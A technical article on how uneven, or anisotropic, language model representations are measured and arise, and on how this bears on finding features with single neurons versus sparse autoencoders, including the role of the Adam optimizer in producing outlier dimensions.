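# Isotropic Representations and the Search for Features in Language Models

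## Features, neurons and directions inside a language model

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It represents each piece as a vector, a long list of numbers. These vectors are isotropic if they spread evenly over the available directions. In most language models they are anisotropic, meaning that a few coordinates or directions account for much of the variation. Some training methods and preprocessing steps reduce this unevenness. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model computes by finding the human-readable properties, or features, that the vectors carry. Some look for features in single coordinates or neurons. Others train a second, small network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find meaningful directions in the vectors. Anything that changes how the vectors are distributed may make either search easier or harder.

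### The transformer and its residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a starting vector of $d$ numbers for each one in an embedding matrix. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, usually called the MLP, for multi-layer perceptron. Neither block replaces the vector $x$ that it receives. It computes something from $x$ and adds the result:

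$$x_{\text{mid}} = x + \text{Attn}(\text{Norm}(x)), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = x_{\text{mid}} + \text{MLP}(\text{Norm}(x_{\text{mid}}))$$

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding and everything the earlier blocks have added. The stream is a communication channel that does no processing of its own. Each block writes to it, and later blocks read from it, through matrix multiplications. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts it into one score for each entry in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the model's probabilities for the next token. A representation, or activation vector, is the list of numbers the model holds for one token at one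 layer.

The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its parallel heads assigns weights to the current and earlier positions, takes a weighted sum of their vectors through a narrow projection (often 64 or 128 dimensions), and adds the result to the current token's stream. The normalisation step, Norm, controls the size of the vectors. LayerNorm, the older version, subtracts the average of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale, and adds a learned offset. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square.

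The MLP works on each token separately:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\; g(W_{\text{in}}\, x)$$

Here $g$ is a nonlinear function that acts on one number at a time. A common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) reserves "neuron" for the individual numbers that come out of $g$, and uses "dimension" or "unit" for the entries of any other vector. Each neuron has a row of $W_{\text{in}}$, which acts as a pattern detector on the residual stream, and a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, which the MLP adds to the stream in proportion to the neuron's value. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Halfway through a 50-layer model, the number of neurons that have already written to the stream is therefore about 100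 times the number of dimensions, and the same number of neurons will read from it in the remaining layers.

### Features as directions

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as a word being plural, a passage being in Korean, or a sentence naming a particular person. Defining the term precisely has proved difficult. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions without committing to any, though they wrote with one of them in mind. It defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would represent with a dedicated neuron.

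The usual way to model features is as directions. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the representation is approximately a sum,

$$x \approx \sum_i a_i\, d_i .$$

According to the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent features as directions in their activation vectors. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, where taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen". Researchers have found similar evidence in full language models, including directions for whether a factual statement is true. Directions also suit the architecture, because a later block that multiplies the residual stream by a matrix can read a direction with a single row of weights. A feature may be a complicated function of the text, since only the step from features to vector has to be linear. The hypothesis doesn't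 cover everything a model represents. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) cites work that found curved structures, such as the days of the week arranged on a circle.

A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions, but a language model could plausibly use many more features than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models store the extra features in directions that are only nearly perpendicular. This causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, a block that reads the direction of another picks up a weak false signal.

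In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues showed that training can lead a network to represent more features than it has dimensions. They trained a small network to compress several features into fewer dimensions and recover them with $x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$, where the columns of $W$ are the feature directions. Given five features, two dimensions and inputs in which most features were active at once, the network kept the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored extra ones at oblique angles, which it never did without the ReLU.

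Sparsity lets a model store more features than it has dimensions with few errors. For example, five unit vectors spaced 72 degrees apart around a circle can represent five features in two dimensions. If one feature is active with strength 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81. Adding a bias of −0.31 and applying a ReLU removes these four false signals and leaves the true one at 0.69, which can be rescaled to 1. But if two features 144 degrees apart are both active, each reads 0.19 and the inactive feature between them reads 0.62, so the same bias and ReLU remove both true signals and leave a false one. If features are rarely active, such collisions hardly ever happen, and the extra storage is worth the occasional error.

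### Two ways to look for features

The older approach is to take one coordinate or neuron at a time, collect the texts on which its value is highest, and see what they have in common. Researchers then often set its value to zero and check whether the model loses the corresponding ability. They have found coordinates and neurons for grammatical number, sentiment and particular programming languages, among other things.

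The chief obstacle to interpreting a language model neuron by neuron is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Superposition would explain such mixtures, but it isn't the only possible cause. The paper gives the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. The average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$ if the neuron fires in only one context and $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ if it fires in two, so training favours the mixed neuron even without superposition.

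A sparse autoencoder (SAE) drops the assumption that features sit on single units. It is a network with one wide hidden layer, trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the encoder and decoder are

$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, z + b_{\text{pre}}$$

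The vector $z$ has $n$ entries, called latents, with $n$ usually much larger than $d$. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a candidate feature direction, and the matching latent gives the strength of that feature on the current token. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the latents' absolute values, and it pushes most of them to zero. A higher weight $\lambda$ on the penalty gives fewer active latents and a worse reconstruction. Implementations usually fix the dictionary directions at length one, because otherwise the network could reduce the penalty just by shrinking its latents and lengthening the directions to match.

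The L1 penalty has a side effect. Suppose one latent alone accounts for a component of size $a$ along its direction. The loss $(a - z)^2 + \lambda z$ is smallest at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent comes out too small even when the SAE has found exactly the right feature. The TopK variant of Gao and colleagues avoids this shrinkage by keeping the $k$ largest latents and setting the others to zero:

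$$z = \text{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{pre}})\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 .$$

TopK sets the number of active latents directly, so it no longer depends on tuning $\lambda$. In their experiments, TopK also reconstructed activations better than the ReLU version at equal sparsity. They first subtracted the average of each input vector's coordinates from every coordinate, then scaled the vector to length one.

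Dictionaries vary widely in size. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 MLP neurons into anywhere from 512 to 131,072 features, and Gao and colleagues trained an SAE with 16 million latents on the residual stream of GPT-4. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) is a more ordinary case. It uses SAEs with about 32,000 latents on the 768-dimensional residual stream of GPT-2, a 43-fold expansion. To label a latent, researchers read the texts that activate it most, or look at which output words its direction makes more likely.

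SAEs find units that are easier to interpret than the raw coordinates, at least in some layers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) had a language model describe each unit and then predict its activity from the description. On the residual stream of a small model, SAE features scored well above single coordinates, random directions and directions found by principal and independent component analysis. This advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer. SAE reconstruction also loses information. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of their largest SAE, prediction fell to the level of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Interest in neurons has also revived. De Varda and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which circuits traced through MLP neurons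 were as sparse as circuits built from SAE features.

### Which coordinates can mean something

Whether it makes sense to inspect single coordinates depends on where in the model they are. In the residual stream, the architecture gives no reason to expect anything from them. Take any rotation $Q$, that is, a matrix with $Q^\top Q = I$, and replace every residual vector $x$ with $Qx$. Then adjust the weights to compensate:

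- each embedding $e$ becomes $Qe$;
- each matrix that reads from the stream gets $Q^\top$ on its right, so that $W_{\text{in}}$ becomes $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top$, and likewise for the attention inputs and the unembedding;
- each matrix that writes to the stream gets $Q$ on its left, so that $W_{\text{out}}$ becomes $Q W_{\text{out}}$, and likewise for the attention outputs.

An MLP in the altered model computes $W_{\text{in}} Q^\top Q x = W_{\text{in}} x$, so its neurons take the same values as before. Its output is $Q$ times the old output, and adding that to $Qx$ gives $Q$ times the old sum. The same reasoning applies to every block up to the unembedding, where $Q^\top$ cancels the rotation and leaves the predictions unchanged. The embeddings, all the layers and the output must share a single rotation, as *ARO* (2026) stresses, because the additions would otherwise mix vectors from different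 coordinate systems.

RMSNorm without learned scales divides a vector by a multiple of its length. Rotation preserves length, so rotating before or after normalisation gives the same result. The learned scales act on individual coordinates, but they can be multiplied into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction in which all coordinates are equal. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proves the rotation result as a theorem. It first converts LayerNorm models by building the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream.

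A privileged basis is a set of axes that differs from randomly chosen directions in its statistics or its function. The rotation argument implies that the residual stream should not have one. A feature should then lie at no particular angle to the axes, with roughly $1/\sqrt{d}$ of its length on each coordinate, or about 4 per cent in GPT-2's 768 dimensions. However, the argument is about what the model can compute, and training may still produce some of the equivalent versions more often than others. The evidence from trained models is mixed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) reports that the residual streams of separately trained copies of one small model differ by what looks like a random rotation. De Varda and colleagues found that the coordinates of 12 models match linguistic features slightly better than random axes do, but far worse than the best possible axes.

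The argument fails for MLP neurons because $g$ acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs $(1, -1)$, ReLU turns these into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. In general, no adjustment to the surrounding matrices can correct this difference. The architecture therefore privileges the neurons' axes, so it is reasonable to ask what a single neuron represents, although the answer may be several unrelated things, as with the polysemantic neurons.

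An SAE, by contrast, doesn't need a privileged basis. Rotating every activation vector, and the encoder and decoder weights to match, changes neither the reconstruction error nor the latents. Stretching some directions and shrinking others can change how the SAE allocates its latents, because squared error counts a unit of error the same in every direction. Making representations isotropic can involve both kinds of change. It evens out the variance across directions, and in the strictest form of isotropy, no axis stands out from any other direction. If training makes a model's representations isotropic, does that help or hurt these two ways of finding features?

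## How uneven language model representations are and how this is measured

Isotropy has three meanings in work on language models, and a set of vectors can be isotropic in one sense but not in another. Let $\mu$ be the average of a model's representations over many tokens, and let $\Sigma$ be their covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each coordinate and the covariance of each pair of coordinates.

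- Representations are centred if $\mu = 0$.
- They are white if they are centred and $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, so that every direction has the same variance and no two coordinates correlate.
- They are rotation-symmetric if $x$ and $Qx$ have the same distribution for every rotation $Q$.

Each condition implies the ones above it. *IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) defines isotropy by the covariance matrix alone, so a cloud of vectors can be isotropic in this sense and still lie far from the origin. The paper also points out that equal variance in every direction doesn't fix the cloud's shape. Points from an isotropic Gaussian form a ball, but points that fill a cube evenly also have equal variance in every direction. The cube isn't rotation-symmetric, because turning it moves its corners.

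Anisotropy is separate from whether the coordinate axes form a privileged basis, which depends on how the cloud lies relative to the axes. A cube with its faces perpendicular to the axes can be white, yet its axes are privileged because the points are distributed differently along them than along a random direction. Conversely, an anisotropic cloud can have no privileged basis. A random rotation $Q$ of a long, thin cloud turns its covariance matrix $\Sigma$ into $Q\Sigma Q^\top$, which has the same eigenvalues, so the cloud stays just as long and thin. But its long direction now lies at a random angle to the axes, so no axis stands out from other randomly chosen directions.

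### What the measures capture and miss

The most common measure is average cosine similarity. The cosine of two vectors is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, averaged it over random pairs of tokens:

$$A = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x \cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}\right] = \left\lVert\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{x}{\lVert x\rVert}\right] \right\rVert^2$$

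The second form holds because $x$ and $y$ are independent draws from the same distribution. It shows that $A$ depends only on how strongly the vectors share a common direction. A long, thin cloud placed symmetrically around the origin scores 0, because its vectors point one way as often as the opposite way. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, argue that average cosine therefore doesn't measure isotropy. It roughly tests whether the vectors are centred. A more direct test is the mean-norm ratio in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026), which divides the length of the mean vector by the average length of the vectors.

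Average cosine also depends on how much text goes into each vector. Researchers often average the token vectors in each sentence before comparing sentences. Averaging keeps any offset that all tokens share but partly cancels the differences between them. *Mean-Pooled Cosine Similarity is Not Length-Invariant* (2026) shows that the cosine between such averages rises with the length of the texts, whatever they are about.

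For centred vectors, the spread of the cosines is more informative than their average. *Rethinking Projector Training in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) proves that if the vectors have similar lengths, the variance of the cosine is close to $1/d_{\text{eff}}$, where $d_{\text{eff}}$ is the effective dimension. If $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots \ge \lambda_d$ are the eigenvalues of $\Sigma$, meaning the variances along its principal components, then

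$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

This equals $d$ when all the variances are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. IsoScore, the measure of Rudman and colleagues, is the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 1. They define it in several steps. They rotate the data onto its principal components, rescale the list of variances to a fixed length, measure its distance from a list of ones, and convert that distance into a fraction of dimensions used. The algebra simplifies to

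$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{d_{\text{eff}} - 1}{d - 1}.$$

IsoScore doesn't depend on the mean or the choice of axes. It gives a ball and a cube the same score, so even a perfect 1 doesn't establish rotation symmetry. A single large variance can push the score nearly to zero. If one direction holds 97 per cent of the variance, $d_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/0.97^2 \approx 1.06$, so in 768 dimensions the IsoScore is below 0.0001, however evenly the remaining variance is spread. Small samples also lower the score. In Rudman and Eickhoff's example, 700 points from a 768-dimensional Gaussian with a true score of 0.86 would yield only about half that. Their variant, IsoScore\*, corrects for this and can serve as a training penalty.

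A simpler measure is the PC1 share, $\lambda_1 / \sum_i \lambda_i$, which is the fraction of the variance that lies along the first principal component (PC1), the direction in which the representations vary most. It doesn't distinguish representations that have one dominant direction and vary about equally along hundreds of others from representations that vary along only two or three. Some researchers therefore count how many components it takes to reach 98 per cent of the variance. *Compression Hacking* (Zang, Ning and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. This ratio depends only on those two values, and the constant added to keep the covariance matrix invertible affects the smallest.

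None of these measures can detect a privileged basis, because none of them changes when the whole cloud rotates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, proposed coordinate kurtosis for this purpose. It treats the $d$ coordinates of one activation vector as a sample and measures how heavy the tails are:

$$\kappa(x) = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2\right)^2}$$

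The coordinates of a random direction in a high-dimensional space look like draws from a Gaussian. If every feature lies along a random direction, the activation vector is a sum of such directions, so its coordinates also look Gaussian and their kurtosis should be about 3. In a model with 200 million parameters, the kurtosis of the residual stream, averaged over tokens, was far above 3. After a fixed random rotation, the same activations had an average kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

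A high kurtosis is therefore evidence of a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 doesn't prove that there is none. Elhage and colleagues note that features on single coordinates would also produce 3 if their strengths followed a Gaussian distribution, though they consider this unlikely because they expect many features to be sparse. Kurtosis also doesn't measure how evenly the variance is distributed, since a random rotation brings it close to 3 for almost any cloud of points.

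The variance along a direction is also a poor guide to its importance. Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, edited the final representations of ten models along the 5 per cent of directions that the unembedding matrix amplifies least. These edits moved the output scores less than random edits of the same length, but altered the predicted probabilities several times as much. They also altered the probabilities far more than edits along the directions of largest variance that moved the scores by the same amount.

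### A worked example

Suppose each token's vector has 1,000 coordinates. One equals 100 at every token, and the other 999 are independent Gaussian values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of each vector is about $100^2 + 999 = 10{,}999$, and the dot product of two random tokens' vectors is about $100^2 = 10{,}000$. Their cosine is therefore about $10{,}000/10{,}999 \approx 0.91$. The coordinate kurtosis is about 825, not far below the maximum, which is roughly the number of coordinates.

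A random rotation preserves every length and dot product, so the cosine stays at 0.91. But it spreads the value of 100 over all the axes, adding about $100/\sqrt{1000} \approx 3.2$ to a typical coordinate, with a random sign. The coordinates now look Gaussian, and the kurtosis drops to about 3. Centring instead subtracts the mean vector, which removes the 100 and lowers the average cosine to 0.

This has little to do with the variances. The large coordinate never changes, so it has no variance, and the other 999 have equal variance. IsoScore is therefore 0.999 before and after each operation. If the large coordinate is instead +100 at half the tokens and −100 at the other half, the average cosine is 0 from the start, because pairs with cosine 0.91 and −0.91 are equally common. But one direction then accounts for 91 per cent of the variance, so IsoScore is almost zero.

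| Vectors | Average cosine | IsoScore | PC1 share | Coordinate kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One coordinate always 100 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.1% | about 825 |
| The same, randomly rotated | 0.91 | 0.999 | 0.1% | about 3 |
| The same, centred | 0 | 0.999 | 0.1% | about 3 |
| One coordinate +100 or −100 | 0 | 0.0002 | 91% | about 825 |
| The same, randomly rotated | 0 | 0.0002 | 91% | about 3 |

The last row is the anisotropic cloud without a privileged basis. Average cosine and kurtosis both miss its unevenness.

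Averaging the tokens of a text raises the cosine here too. In the first row, the cosine is 0.91 between individual tokens and 0.99 between the averages of two unrelated ten-token texts.

### Evidence from trained models

Ethayarajh measured GPT-2, BERT (a transformer that reads text in both directions) and ELMo (an older recurrent network). The average cosine similarity between random words was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer, which ignores context. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to almost 1 in the last layer. Researchers should therefore compare other similarities with this average. If random words have an average cosine of 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than an average pair of random words.

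Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found that a few coordinates cause most of the high average cosine. The cosine of $x$ and $y$ is a sum of one term per coordinate, $x_i y_i / (\lVert x\rVert \lVert y\rVert)$, so they averaged each term separately. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 coordinates contributed 97 per cent of an average cosine of 0.89. In two layers of XLNet, a transformer from the same period, one coordinate contributed more than 99 per cent. These are outlier dimensions, fixed coordinates with far larger values than the rest. The one in XLNet's last layer has a mean of 180, while the other coordinates have a mean of −0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.77. If it were 180 for every token, two random tokens would have a cosine of about 0.99, much as in the worked example.

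But these coordinates aren't constant. Timkey and van Schijndel also removed the coordinate that contributed most to the average and compared the new cosines with the originals across token pairs. In BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5 per cent of the variance in the originals, so a single coordinate had largely determined which pairs looked similar. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, subtracting the mean barely brought the cosines closer to human judgements of word similarity. Subtracting the mean and then dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation worked best overall. The last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet therefore combine the two cases in the table, a large offset and a large variance.

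Rudman and colleagues found low IsoScores, below 0.18, in every layer of GPT, GPT-2, BERT and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT). Unlike average cosine, IsoScore showed no significant trend toward more anisotropy in later layers. Much of the apparent increase in anisotropy with depth may therefore come from a growing offset.

The overall figures can also hide a more even structure on a smaller scale. *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) identified isolated clusters of vectors and argued that isotropy exists within them. This is compatible with overall anisotropy because the total covariance is the covariance within clusters plus the covariance of their centres. Ten cluster centres can add variance in at most nine directions, and if they lie far apart, those directions dominate. However, the finding is sensitive to the method. Centring each cluster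 removes any shared offset, so average cosine similarity would fall even if the variance within clusters were very uneven. Analyses have also disagreed about whether GPT-2 shows the effect.

Multilingual models are also uneven, but to very different degrees. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) compared random sentences in layer 8 of three models. The average cosine similarity was 0.92 in XLM-R, 0.73 in multilingual BERT and 0.35 in a version of XLM-R fine-tuned to produce sentence vectors. One coordinate accounted for 0.77 of XLM-R's 0.92. In the last layer of multilingual BERT, the average was still 0.61 though no coordinate contributed more than 0.03, so an offset can be large without a dominant coordinate. These figures describe averages over whole sentences, so they probably overstate the similarity of single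 tokens.

In more recent models, average cosine and the variance measures can disagree sharply. Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, studied 21 models with up to 14 billion parameters. Qwen3-8B and the older OPT-6.7B both had an average cosine of 0.99, but explaining 98 per cent of the variance took only two principal components in Qwen3-8B and 3,477 in OPT-6.7B. Both models have a large offset, but the variance is very concentrated in Qwen3-8B and widely spread in OPT-6.7B, which resembles the first row of the table.

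One common method for measuring how much languages share their representations first keeps only the components that account for 98 per cent of the variance. In models like Qwen3-8B, this leaves two directions and discards most of the information about which language a text is in.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the PC1 share in the middle layers of ten models. It ranged from 70 per cent in Gemma-2-9B to 99.9 per cent in Qwen-2.5-7B, with 97 per cent in both GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute these high shares to massive activations, which are extreme values in outlier dimensions at a few tokens, typically the first in the text. A few tokens can have this effect because variance depends on squared values. If the large coordinate in the worked example equals 1,000 at one token in every thousand and 0 elsewhere, its variance is 999,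 as much as that of all the other coordinates together.

When Delisle and Tan left out the first position, the PC1 share of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 97 to 3 per cent, but that of Qwen-2.5-7B stayed at 99.7 per cent. A PC1 share therefore means little unless we know which tokens were included. A dominant PC1 also distorts the usual scores for sparse autoencoders.

The choice of tokens affects cosines too. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) compared the last tokens of different prompts and found average cosines of about 0.2 in a Llama and a Mistral model, and about 0.8 in a Pythia model. The low value for Llama fits the finding that most of Llama-3.1-8B's unevenness comes from the first position.

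Little of this unevenness is present in the input embeddings of current models. *LLaCO* (2026) reports average cosines between 0.016 and 0.030 for the embedding matrices of eight models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, cosines of random vectors with 4,096 coordinates have a standard deviation of about 0.016. The averages are still positive, which agrees with *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (2025). It found mostly positive cosines in the embeddings of almost all the models it examined, sometimes by a wide margin. Most of the offset must arise in the layers after the embedding, at least in Qwen3-8B.

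### Token frequency and self-attention

Outlier dimensions aren't the only proposed source of anisotropy. An older explanation starts from the output layer and the many rare tokens in a vocabulary. The model scores token $v$ by the dot product of an output vector $w_v$ with the final representation $h$, and the softmax function turns all the scores into probabilities $p_v$. The gradient of the prediction loss with respect to the output vector is

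$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h,$$

where $y_v$ is 1 if $v$ is the correct next token and 0 otherwise. For a token that almost never occurs, $y_v$ is nearly always 0. Each training step then pushes its output vector a little way in the direction of $-h$. If the representations have any common component, the vectors of all rare tokens drift the same way. The model can then lower all their scores at once by enlarging that component, which strengthens the drift. In models that use one matrix for both input and output, the input embeddings drift as well.

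Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, trace this account to Jun Gao and colleagues (2019) and Biś and colleagues (2021). Biś and colleagues reported that subtracting the mean makes the vectors almost perfectly isotropic. Rudman and colleagues object that the score used for this claim is near its maximum for any centred data. The result is therefore good evidence of a large offset but not of even variance.

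Hämmerl and colleagues found some evidence that frequency plays a role in multilingual BERT. The average cosine in its last layer was 0.49 for English and 0.69 for Swahili, and it was generally higher for languages with less training text. Sundanese was an exception, with even less training text than Swahili but a lower average cosine.

But rare tokens can't be the whole explanation. Godey and colleagues measured models that read and predict single characters or bytes, whose vocabularies have no long tail of rare words. Their average cosine similarity was at least as high as that of models that use larger tokens. Transformers trained on speech averaged at least 0.2 in every layer, and several image transformers were anisotropic too. Most image networks built from convolutions instead of attention had averages close to 0.

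Godey and colleagues therefore examined self-attention. They took an untrained transformer block and added the same random vector $b$ to all its inputs. The block slightly raised the average cosine, whatever the length of $b$. As $b$ grew longer, the attention weights concentrated on fewer tokens. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of a query and a key, which are linear functions of the tokens' vectors. Adding $b$ to every input adds the term $(W_Q b)\cdot(W_K x_j)$ to the score of token $j$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce queries and keys. A longer $b$ makes these terms differ more between tokens, so the softmax concentrates the weights on fewer of them.

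The same pattern appeared in intermediate versions of a BERT model saved during training. The average query and the average key drifted along the same line, in either the same or opposite directions, while attention became sharper. Godey and colleagues suggest that training favors sharp attention and that this produces the drift. The evidence is consistent with this, but the drift could also have another cause and sharpen attention as a side effect.

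The word "inherent" in their title is also too strong. Two of the image transformers they tested, ViT and MiT, had low average cosines despite using self-attention. Self-attention isn't necessary for a strong offset either. *Lost in State Space* (2026) examined Mamba, a language model that replaces attention with a recurrent state. Its states after each of ten unrelated sentences had an average cosine of 0.9999, although the averages of its token outputs had an average cosine of only 0.45.

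Both explanations concern the offset, which centring removes. They don't explain the uneven variance that remains, such as the PC1 shares of 70 per cent or more that Delisle and Tan found in centred activations. They also don't explain why the largest values fall on single coordinates. *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* attributes this to the Adam optimizer, based on experiments.

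## How training produces outlier dimensions

Large values in the residual stream fall on a few fixed coordinates, although the rotation argument implies that they should spread over many. An explanation has to cover both the size of these values and their alignment with the axes, which may have different causes. Attention, for instance, may favour very large values, but it can't by itself determine which axis they fall on, because the attention scores stay the same when the stream and the weights rotate together.

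### Ruling out LayerNorm and rounding errors

Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause of the alignment in their 200-million-parameter model, whose residual stream has 1,280 dimensions. They counted any value with a magnitude above 6 as an outlier. On a test batch of 128 texts with 1,024 tokens each, a typical layer had 20 to 60 coordinates with at least one outlier, and the number grew with depth. They had already confirmed from the model's high kurtosis that the axes were privileged, so they tested possible causes one at a time.

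LayerNorm was an obvious possible cause, because its mean subtraction and learned scales both depend on the axes. A second model instead used a version of RMSNorm that has one learned scale for the whole vector and works identically in any rotated coordinate system. It performed as well as the original, and its residual stream was at least as heavy-tailed.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers store numbers with limited digits, so adding a small number to a large one can lose the small one. Near 1,000, for example, a common 16-bit format can store only multiples of 0.5, so adding 0.1 to 1,000 gives 1,000. Training might therefore keep features of very different sizes on separate coordinates. To test this, Elhage and colleagues rotated all the weights of the trained model with the modified normalisation, as in the rotation argument. The rotation hardly changed the prediction loss,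 which had been about 3.02. The loss varied far more between models trained from different random starting weights. The finished model therefore didn't depend on its axes.

Rounding could still have affected the gradients during training, so the researchers trained two more models with fixed random rotations built in. In the shared-rotation model, every layer applies the same rotation to what it reads from the residual stream and reverses it before writing back. In the independent-rotation model, every read and every write has its own rotation. The neighbouring weights can absorb these rotations, so both models can compute the same functions as an ordinary transformer. Both reached the same loss as the original model, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

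In the shared-rotation model, however, the outliers had only moved from the residual stream's coordinate system to that of the weights. When Elhage and colleagues measured the vectors after the rotation, just before the MLP's input weights, the tails were about as heavy as in the original model. In the independent-rotation model, where no two layers share a coordinate system, the tails at this point were only slightly heavy, mainly in early layers. So a single layer produces little alignment by itself, and large outliers appear when many layers use the same axes.

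These results are hard to explain by a cause in the residual stream itself, such as rounding in its sums. They suggest a cause that acts on individual weights. The strongest remaining candidate was Adam, the optimizer (the rule that converts gradients into changes to the weights). Elhage and colleagues didn't regard Adam's role as proved, since they had reached it by elimination.

### Why Adam depends on the coordinate system

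The simplest optimizer is stochastic gradient descent (SGD). It moves the weights $\theta$ against the gradient $g_t$ of the loss, with a step size, or learning rate, $\eta$:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Adam keeps two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t} + \epsilon}$$

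The squaring and division apply to each weight separately. The hats mark averages that have been corrected for starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

Suppose we rotate the weights, so that $\theta$ becomes $Q\theta$. The gradient becomes $Qg$, and an SGD step gives

$$Q\theta - \eta\, Qg = Q(\theta - \eta g).$$

If we rotate the coordinates of the residual stream, an SGD step gives the same result as before with the same rotation applied. Momentum, a running average of past gradients, doesn't change this, because averaging rotated gradients gives the same result as rotating their average. If the initial weights come from an isotropic Gaussian and the normalisation uses a single scale for all coordinates, nothing in SGD favours one residual coordinate over another. A preferred axis could arise only by chance, which is very unlikely in a high-dimensional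 space.

Adam lacks this property because the squares of the entries of $Qg$ aren't $Q$ times the squares of the entries of $g$. For example, if two weights have gradient $(1, 0.1)$, then $\hat m = g$ and $\hat v = g^2$ on the first step, so Adam moves each weight by $\eta$ against the sign of its gradient, a step of $-\eta(1, 1)$. If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the gradient becomes $(0.64, 0.78)$, and the step is again $-\eta(1, 1)$. Rotating this step back gives $-\eta(1.41, 0)$, so Adam moves the same model in a direction 45 degrees away from the step it took in the original coordinates.

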